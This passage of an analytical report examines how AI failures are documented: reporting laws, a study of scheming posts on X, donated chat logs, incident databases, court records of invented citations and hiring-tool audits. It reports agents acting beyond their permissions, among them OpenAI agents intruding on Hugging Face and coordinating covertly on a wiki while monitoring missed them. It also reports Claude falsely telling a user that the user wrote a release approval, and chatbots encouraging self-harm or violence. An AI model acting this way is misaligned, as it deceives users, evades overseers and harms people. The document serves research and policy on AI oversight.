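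The framework has produced more public detail than SB 53 has, but OpenAI can change it or stop publishing without breaking any law. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the company acknowledged some incidents, including the RubyGems attack, only after others had reported them. A voluntary scheme like this adds to what the public knows about failures that a company is willing to discuss.

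### California's plans to widen its law

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the list of reportable incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Two years earlier, he vetoed Wiener's SB 1047, a stricter bill that Wiener believes would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

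Newsom published the recommendations on November 18. According to Random Lengths News, they include more incident reporting, independent safety testing during training and after release, and state power to order a model's emergency shutdown. Most of this would require new legislation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had also urged California that month to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

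Independent testing during training might find incidents that the developer had missed, which a wider definition cannot do. How much testers found would depend on their access to the developer's logs.

### A developer can report only what it finds

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so a developer that investigates slowly gets a later deadline, and one that never investigates may not get one at all. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June but did not understand how serious they were. If the law had covered such events, OpenAI could have argued that it discovered nothing reportable until July.

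Küsters, drawing on a talk by OpenAI staff at a security conference in August, writes that the monitoring designed for this behaviour did not detect it. The written reasoning of some models had apparently described their actions as illegitimate, but those passages were difficult to find among millions of records in time to act.

Searching old records can uncover more incidents. According to Hardwareluxx, the three cases Anthropic reported in July came from a review of more than 140,000 old test runs. A duty to report discovered incidents would not have required that review.

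Existing laws go some way toward requiring developers to look for incidents. Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can sue a company that doesn't follow its own plan. But the company writes the plan, and the law defines incidents so narrowly that the company could comply and still miss another case like RubyGems.

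NHTSA's order has a better trigger, because a car company must act when it hears of a crash from any source. If California adopted a similar rule, a credible complaint from a website owner would start the developer's reporting deadline. Cal OES could also pass complaints from the public to the developers that might be responsible and require them to search their logs. RubyGems could have filed such a complaint on May 12, the day it announced the attack, if anyone there had suspected an AI agent.

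## Conversations with AI that users publish or donate

A user who sees an agent delete the wrong files has evidence of the failure, even if the developer never learns of it. Reporting laws make little use of such evidence. Researchers have started to collect it by searching for conversations that users post online or by asking users to donate their records.

### Searching X for misbehaving AI

For *Scheming in the wild*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched posts on X from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 for cases of scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, in which an AI system only disobeyed or only concealed something, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction qualifies.

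The researchers used more than 1,000 keywords to find posts. A post had to mention AI, contain a term or emoji suggesting misbehaviour ("sabotage", "without permission") or alarm ("yikes", a skull emoji), and include an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model then discarded posts that were clearly unrelated to scheming, with instructions to keep any doubtful ones. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 means the evidence is clear and scheming-related behaviour is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error, although the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor.

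| Step | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 3,391,950 posts |
| First model's screening | 183,420 posts |
| Score of 5 or more | 895 posts |
| Removal of duplicates | 698 incidents |

The study's abstract describes the 183,420 posts as transcripts, but they had only passed a loose filter, and about 1 in 200 passed the next step. The final count of 698 incidents also depends heavily on the score threshold. Of these incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold to 6 would have left 182.

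Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In that incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its standing instructions, which were not designed to provoke anything like this.

In another case, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then told the user that the user had written the message. In a third, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs. The researchers acknowledge that misunderstood instructions could explain this deletion and several of the other most harmful cases. The website case is better evidence of deception, because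 Claude gave a false account of what it had done.

### Errors in scoring and counting

Two experts scored 52 posts to check the model. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. The model's result is respectable, but it isn't an error rate. The researchers picked the posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the mix was very different from that of the 183,420 posts the model scored.

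If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to 1 in every 400 harmless posts, it would produce about 460 false reports among 183,420 posts, about half of the 895 it found. A test on 52 posts is far too small to detect such a rare error, and too small to show whether an Anthropic model judges complaints about Anthropic's products fairly.

Removing duplicates was difficult too. One story, about an agent that deleted hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated orders to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The researchers describe a final manual review of the larger groups, but they also list Claude Opus 4.6 among the tools for this step.

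The review counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five separate incidents. Two appear to concern the same deleted database, two concern the same deleted code, and the fifth is a round-up of several companies' failures. The database deletion also closely resembles one that Fortune reported in July 2025, three months before the study period. Such mistakes probably change the total only slightly, and the software may also have merged some separate incidents.

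### Did misbehaviour really increase fivefold?

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. If incidents had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 112 in the last month. This is good evidence that the increase did not come just from more people discussing AI misbehaviour on X. The study's statistical tests also rule out chance but can't identify the cause.

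Growing use of agents, which increases exposure, is a likely cause. OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, came out in November 2025 and features in several of the best-known incidents.

A shift from chatbots to agents could also raise the share of posts that score 5 or more. The scoring model is instructed to treat a chatbot's false statement as an ordinary error unless there is evidence of a strategy. If an agent deletes files after being told not to, the log shows both the order and the deletion, which is much stronger evidence. Comparing against the total number of posts does not correct for this.

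People may also have become more willing to post good evidence, especially after seeing others' posts attract attention. Faked screenshots are a less likely explanation. For them to explain the whole difference, about two-thirds of the last month's incidents would have to be fake, and almost none of the first month's.

The researchers list wider use of agents, more capable models and changes in reporting as possible causes. They say their method cannot reliably show whether models have become more prone to scheming.

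The Centre has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds. Eastern Eye reports that the observatory still counts cases with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. The later figures come from *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a report on the observatory's August update by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
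|---|---|---|
| October 12 to November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| February 9 to March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to August 7, 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The daily count peaked at 10.5 in March, halved by June and then doubled in July. The behavior of AI models probably did not change that much that quickly. Public attention probably explains part of the July increase, since Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents that month. The observatory can quickly show that something has changed, but finding out why requires other evidence.

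The search is more useful for finding kinds of failure that other records miss. According to *Scheming in the wild*, the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of the incidents. The OECD's news-based monitor covers the study's nearly 700 cases in one entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

X's users include many technology professionals, so the search probably finds too many coding failures and too few in schools or hospitals. The model that scores posts is also instructed to discount those by users who seem paranoid, or who have long conversations with a chatbot about its consciousness. This makes sense in a search for scheming, but it excludes some of the people whom chatbots may harm most.

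### Chat logs from people who say a chatbot harmed them

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 4,761 complete conversations from 19 users, with 391,562 messages. Some users volunteered through a survey the researchers advertised. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred a few.

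The logs show how a delusion develops over weeks, which a screenshot of a single exchange would not. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. Another asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then repeatedly revised it and pasted it into new conversations. The chatbot eventually told the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

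Moore and colleagues used a language model to check each message for 28 features. In 21.2% of their messages, chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages.

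The users wrote 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After the 82 messages about violence towards others, it encouraged the user in a third of cases. (One passage gives 17%, which seems to be the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.)

Two researchers read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of the 133 violent ones, so 38% of the violence labels were wrong. The same check would improve *Scheming in the wild*, and a small team could read its 895 posts in a few weeks. This would catch false alarms but not missed cases. Finding those would require reading a random sample of the posts that the model rejected.

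The 19 logs can't show how often chatbots cause delusions, because everyone in the study believed a chatbot had harmed them, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group of unharmed users. If chatbots claim to be sentient just as often in long conversations that end well, the claim may have little to do with the harm. Romantic messages may not prolong conversations, because a user already attached to a chatbot would probably both express affection and keep talking.

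### How the choice of witness changes the record

The Human Line Project also collected written accounts from August 2025 to February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 by users and 90 by relatives, partners and others who knew the user. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions and that the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs in 50 of those. The clinicians could not verify the accounts or diagnose the users.

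Users and their families reported different things. Of the users who wrote about themselves, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of accounts by others. Loss of insight, meaning that a person no longer recognizes that their beliefs may be mistaken, was 38 percentage points more common in accounts by others. This is expected, because people who have lost insight are unlikely to report it. All four suicides also came from accounts by others. Minors made up 13% of users who wrote about themselves and 1% of those described by others.

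In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and it introduced memory across conversations the same month. Morrin and colleagues note the overlap in timing but say the pattern may simply reflect growing use. The survey also opened in August 2025, when people would have remembered cases from the preceding months more easily than older ones.

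The two studies do not independently confirm each other, because both drew on the same support group and some people may appear in both. Together they describe specific behaviours that doctors and developers can look for, and researchers could apply Moore and colleagues' list of message features to a more representative set of conversations.

### Recording ordinary use

Researchers could recruit a panel of people who resemble the general population and install a tool in their browsers that records their conversations with chatbots. By counting the conversations with and without failures, they could measure how often people encounter failures, which they can't do with posts on X or donated logs.

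A panel of 5,000 people, each with 100 recorded conversations a month, would capture about 50 cases a month of a serious failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. That is enough to notice if the rate halved or doubled. If the failure occurs once in a million conversations, the panel would capture one case every two months, which would reveal almost nothing about the trend. A panel therefore suits fairly common failures, such as bad medical advice, while searches and donations remain necessary for the rarest.

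WildChat, a dataset that Zhao and colleagues released in 2024, contains a million conversations from people who consented to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. But people who accept such an offer may differ from ordinary users, and they may leave out the most personal parts of a conversation if they know researchers will read it.

Valid consent is hard to obtain. A user can agree to share a conversation about a divorce, but the spouse discussed in it has not agreed. Someone who becomes delusional during the study may no longer be able to give meaningful consent. Researchers who monitor conversations live would also need trained staff at all hours to decide whether to intervene when a user writes a suicidal message.

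The tool could protect privacy by analysing conversations on the participant's own computer and sending back only totals. Researchers could not then check its mistakes, which can be common, as the 38% error rate for violent messages shows. As a compromise, they could ask participants for permission to read a small random sample. Browser tools would still miss coding agents that run outside the browser, and employers would probably refuse to let staff record confidential work.

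### Access to data and protection from retaliation

Outside researchers depend on companies that may dislike their findings. The Centre, for example, needs X to keep supplying posts. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over research into hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, but X appealed. EU law requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data, and the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing this access. However, this access is for research on risks from the platforms themselves, so a study that uses X to observe other companies' agents might not qualify.

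Companies can also retaliate against researchers who run browser panels. In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a tool that copied the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said the tool broke its rules and endangered privacy. An AI developer could similarly ban researchers who record conversations or test its chatbot for failures.

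*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, so that developers can reproduce problems quickly. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws, not only security holes, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. A shared system would send each report to every company affected by the flaw, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

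Legal protection was partial when they wrote. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a study of chatbots and delusions may not count as security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research on AI bias and other harms from the law against bypassing digital locks. It concluded that the obstacles to this research came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. If so, a promise by developers not to ban or sue researchers would help more than a change in copyright law, but developers can withdraw a voluntary promise.

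People who donate their own conversations need a complete copy of the record. Moore and colleagues could not determine which model nine of their 19 participants had used. Developers could fix this by including the model version with every exported message. Researchers could then check whether harm became more common after a particular update.

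## Incident databases built from news and court records

Unlike chat logs and posts on X, which users save and share themselves, incident databases draw on events that a journalist or a judge has already described. Their editors can therefore record only what somebody else noticed and published.

### How three databases collect events

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers and human editors. By about May 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors submit stories they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or search in other languages. The editors group articles about the same event and give the event a number, a title and a date. By mid-November 2026 the incident numbers had reached 1828.

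The nonprofit behind the AI Incident Database has tried to raise money for human editing by offering compliance companies early access to incident data and "direct input into the development of the database", according to the database's post on funding. These companies have no obvious reason to hide AI failures, though they may be most interested in failures that help them sell compliance services.

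The OECD's monitor is almost fully automated. The OECD describes the process step by step:

1. A news service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor receives about 1,000 AI-related events a day.
2. A small OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards (potential harm) or neither.
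3. The models classify the individual articles as well. If most of an event's articles get a different label, the event takes that label.
4. Another OpenAI model writes a title and summary from three of the articles.
5. The same model compares the new summary with up to ten similar entries and decides whether they describe the same event.

The monitor had 14,530 entries around May 2026 and about 19,533 in early December, according to the OECD website. It now adds about 30 a day, so it grows as much in two days as the AI Incident Database does in a month. The OECD uses OpenAI's models to decide whether news about OpenAI counts as an incident. There is no evidence that this biases the results in the company's favour, but the OECD could easily check by running another developer's model on the same stories.

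The third database, the AIAAIC Repository, covers "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Like the AI Incident Database, it accepts public submissions, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

### The German wiki in the OECD's monitor

OpenAI's agents posted on the German wiki DseWiki from May 24 to July 2, 2026. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries on this. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* gives the date as "spring 2024". *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* has the events starting in May 2023, three years too early. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* combines the wiki activity with the attack on Hugging Face, although an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the two were unrelated.

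The Hugging Face attack has at least two more entries of its own. One, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), attributes breaches at Hugging Face and other companies to the agents but also states that no agents left OpenAI's network. These two claims are hard to reconcile.

The wrong years probably arise because journalists seldom give the year in a story about the current year. The headline of the first Reuters report, for example, gave the date only as "this spring". A language model that doesn't use the publication date has to guess the year. The wrong dates may also have contributed to the duplicates, because a model could reasonably classify an event dated to spring 2024 and one that began in May 2023 as different events.

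Timing is another likely cause of duplicates. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days and, the OECD acknowledges, is likely to misclassify later ones as a separate event. News about the wiki continued for weeks as OpenAI, the European Commission and other researchers responded. Important stories therefore probably produce the most duplicates.

By contrast, the AI Incident Database has a single record of the wiki events, Incident 1668, dated May 24, 2026 (AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki*). It brings together the Reuters and TechCrunch stories and OpenAI's own account. But human editors also make mistakes. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which lists the incidents added from May to July, dates one deepfake scam January 1, 2020, which looks like a placeholder, and gives no date for at least three incidents.

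The monitor files entries by the date of the news, so its chart of incidents over time shows when the media covered failures rather than when they happened. For example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website in June 2026, but its entry is dated November 10, when the prime minister announced a new AI regulator in response. A wrong year in a summary therefore does not distort the chart, but duplicate entries do, because each one adds to the total.

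### How much duplicates change a count

For their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for matching cases. They then removed duplicates, safety tests and stories that describe a pattern rather than one event.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, 2024 | 2 | 8 |
| Matching entries, 2025 | 12 | 77 |
| Individual cases, 2024 | 2 | 1 |
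| Individual cases, 2025 | 6 | 3 |

The monitor had more than six times as many matching entries for 2025 but half as many separate cases. Counting its entries would have overstated the number of separate cases about 25-fold. The comparison covers only one topic, and the two searches differed slightly, but not enough to explain so large a gap.

General stories can distort the AI Incident Database too. One of its 2025 entries concerned OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and another concerned an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many cases each entry covered. Their total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of these two entries.

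Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases draw on largely the same news, but they did not measure the overlap. They still consider the databases useful as a minimum count, because so many failures go unreported that even a count with some duplicates is probably below the true total. That is reasonable for common failures but less safe for rare ones, where three entries for one event could easily triple the count.

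### What the news selects

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event is most likely to reach these databases if the harm is sudden, dramatic and plainly due to AI, and if the victim speaks English and has the means to be heard. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

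This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the databases offer some evidence for it. Of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, at least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. After seeing reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. Media outside the country had paid little or no attention to these incidents, some of which dated from 2025. Similar searches in other small countries would probably find more, although Kosovo's election must have produced an unusual number of fakes.

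Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. They are also an unreliable guide to when it occurs, because incidents can be added years later. In May 2026, for example, the database added a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021 that involved facial recognition. Totals for past years therefore keep changing, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* includes the same caution.

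The evidence that the news favours famous companies is weaker. Waymo accounts for at least six of the 18 new incidents involving robots, vehicles and other physical systems. But it also runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, so it would probably appear most often even if journalists covered every company equally.

News coverage of AI also includes many events that are not failures. In November 2026 the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, classified an Australian airline's plan to cut 850 jobs as an AI incident, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components as a hazard. *AIM* is subtitled "Automated media discourse monitor", an accurate description that people overlook when they quote its total as a number of AI failures.

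OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of media coverage, while the share of others shrinks or fluctuates. Coverage of a harm can decline even if the harm has not become rarer.

### Do people agree on what an incident was?

Researchers often want to know which kinds of incident are increasing and how severe they are, which requires classifying each record. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to every incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that only 214 incidents then had labels from the database's main scheme for classifying harm.

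The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, uses a language model to classify the database's incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with labels for ten incidents agreed on by two people with a background in AI research. The two had first classified the incidents independently, and their agreement was only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

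Several models matched or exceeded the human score for severity, but that score was low. On the AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight models agreed with the human labels less than chance would predict. The researchers then rewrote the instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five schemes. However, they tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them, so the result may not hold for other incidents. MIT plans a larger study with incidents set aside for testing.

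For now, a claim that severe AI incidents are increasing depends partly on which person or model rated their severity. Counts based on simpler labels, such as whether an incident involved a vehicle or a chatbot, are probably much more reliable.

### Who uses the databases

Stanford's AI Index and Our World in Data publish yearly totals from the AI Incident Database. The 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have used the MIT tracker's results. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk, and some wanted trend estimates for government research, advocacy and updates to the EU's code of practice for AI developers. In a related survey of 44 people, 95% said they would use such estimates if the methods were sound.

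This shows that people want the information, but not that the databases have prevented any harm. So far, the databases may have been most useful for describing failures. An engineer or official who reads the entries can learn that a type of failure exists and how it unfolds, even if the totals are weak evidence of how often it happens.

### Invented citations in court

Courts have produced a much fuller record of one failure. Language models sometimes invent legal cases, which lawyers and people representing themselves then cite in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions that deal with such material. It normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented content, so an opponent's accusation is not enough.

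The database had 87 cases in May 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025), and 1,455 a year later. By November 2026 it had more than 2,000, including over 800 that involved lawyers, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). The 1,600 cases in the database in June 2026 came from 35 countries. The United States had 1,116, Canada 173, Australia 74 and Britain 59, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

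News-based databases capture only a small share of court cases involving invented citations, because journalists no longer treat these as news unless the law firm is famous or the judge is especially angry. From May to July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 19 incidents under a heading that covers legal filings, journalism and policy documents. Charlotin's database grew by about 145 cases between mid-May and some point in June.

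Courts are good at finding this failure because opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look for it. A lawyer who shows that an opponent cited a fake case damages the opponent's credibility and may win costs. It is also easy to check whether a case exists, and doing so doesn't require the developer's logs. Free Law Project, the nonprofit where Hicks works, offers a free tool that checks citations against a database of more than 18 million.

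In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Judges also find errors themselves. In May 2026 Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. of Louisiana found seven quotations in a lawyer's filing that were false or misrepresented the original ruling. A clerk at the lawyer's firm had already found other fabrications in an earlier draft. The lawyer had asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

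Charlotin has used the database to build an automated reference checker, and the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, has cited the database in an opinion. It isn't known whether these uses have reduced the number of invented citations. The count is still rising, and so is the use of AI. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students working at firms in summer 2026 used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

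### What courts miss

An invented citation can be missing from Charlotin's database for several reasons. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many probably go unnoticed, judges don't mention every one they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings seldom appear in searchable databases. If the parties settle before the judge rules, there may be no decision to find. A lawyer who learns of the mistake early can also withdraw the document quietly.

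Counts also depend on the rules for inclusion. Matthew Lee, a barrister, had listed 100 British cases by October 2026 (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*), compared with Charlotin's 59 in June. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and his count is four months later, so the difference doesn't show how many cases Charlotin missed. People without a lawyer account for 64% of Lee's entries and lawyers for 18%. Lee cautions that these figures don't show who makes more errors. Judges may, for instance, look harder at documents from people without legal training.

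Courts also have little reason to find out which AI system was responsible. Charlotin lists five cases from April to June 2023, and the tool is known in only two, both times ChatGPT. The data don't adjust for ChatGPT's much wider use, though The Straits Times reports that they suggest specialized legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that leading specialized tools gave false information in 17% to 33% of tests.

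The most important gap is in errors that are harder to check. Hicks explains that a lookup can expose a fake case, but someone has to read a real case to see whether it supports the argument. A poor argument is harder still to detect, because only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute can recognize it. In tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to. An opponent who notices such a mistake benefits from keeping quiet. If models stop inventing cases but keep making bad concessions, Charlotin's count will fall while clients continue to lose cases they should have won.

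Sometimes the court itself makes the error. The AI Incident Database includes a 2024 decision in which an Indian tribunal reportedly relied on precedents that AI had invented.

### Where else such records could come from

Invented citations in court filings are well documented in public records because opposing parties and judges already have to read the filings, can check the citations without the developer's help, and often do so in proceedings that end in a published decision. Few other uses of AI meet all these conditions. A hospital, for example, has no duty to report a tumour that software missed if a radiologist caught it in time. When someone at home asks a chatbot about chest pain, usually nobody else sees the answer.

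The school bus cameras in Austin are more like the courts, because they recorded Waymo's cars without anyone having to plan a study of AI. Academic journals check references and insurers check claims, and people increasingly produce both with AI. These and other organizations that check such work could add to the public record with little extra effort by publishing the errors they find.

Courts could turn their count into a rate by checking a random sample of filings. Free Law Project has a version of its lookup tool for software developers that checks every citation in a document. A court could run it on 1,000 randomly chosen filings and have clerks search by hand for each missing case, since some real cases won't be in the collection. If 20 filings contained an invented case, the court could estimate that between about 1% and 3% of all its filings did. Repeating the check every year would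 show whether the problem was getting worse, including in cases that settle and in filings that no opponent had checked.

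## Legally required audits and an experiment on who pays the auditor

A job applicant rejected by software usually can't check the decision the way a lawyer can check an opponent's citations, because she sees neither her own score nor anyone else's. New York City requires employers to have an outsider audit such software. How much an audit reveals depends heavily on who chooses the auditor, who pays and whether anyone checks the work. The best evidence on this comes from factories in India.

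### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that score or select people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

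The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 24 of 100 in another, the second group's impact ratio is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

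The impact ratio has a big advantage over incident database records because it is based on everyone the tool assessed. It therefore gives a rate, and no applicant has to notice or report anything.

### What a bias audit leaves out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed all 116 bias audits the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. About 75% of the published reports used historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. Another 16% used test data, and it was unclear which the rest used.

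In some audits, the auditor gave imaginary applicants random scores, which are no evidence of how the tool treats real people. When an audit uses historical data instead, the auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

Many tools score applicants without selecting them. For these, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may not be the cutoff the employer uses. If 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of those are men, then 8% of the men and 2% of the women get an interview. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, which the audit would not report.

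Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Even a small amount of missing data can change the result. If a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 36 of 100 in another, the ratio of the second group's selection rate to the first's is 0.9. If another 20 rejected applicants didn't state their group but all belonged to the second, its selection rate would really be 36 of 120, and the ratio would fall to 0.75.

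Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits. When they made the deliberately extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to whichever group they were examining, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

The law requires figures only for race, ethnicity and sex, so an audit can miss discrimination by age or disability. Auditors are also allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

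### Why so few employers posted an audit

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early attempt to find out how many employers were complying. About five months after enforcement began, 155 students acting as job seekers examined 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs were exempt. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law covers its use. The term "null compliance" describes this situation, where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required.

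Some employers may have had an audit done and kept it private. A single violation that lasts a whole year costs at most $547,500, and a discrimination case that relies on a published audit could cost far more. Employers with bad results have the strongest reason to stay silent, so the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. In this early sample, 96% of the individual impact ratios were above 0.8. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. (These figures are compatible, because one audit contains many ratios.)

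The published audits are also hard to track over time, because the city keeps no public collection of them and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13 of them.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city relied mainly on complaints and received two in that period, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

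The city received few complaints partly because its hotline often failed to pass them on. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when state auditors called the hotline as a test, 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible. One caller was told to complain to the employer. But even a perfect hotline would not have produced many more complaints, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them don't know to complain about it.

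The city had also examined the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving such things as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. If all 17 are genuine, the city caught at most about 6% of them. The comparison leaves out employers that should have posted an audit but did not, which may be the larger group.

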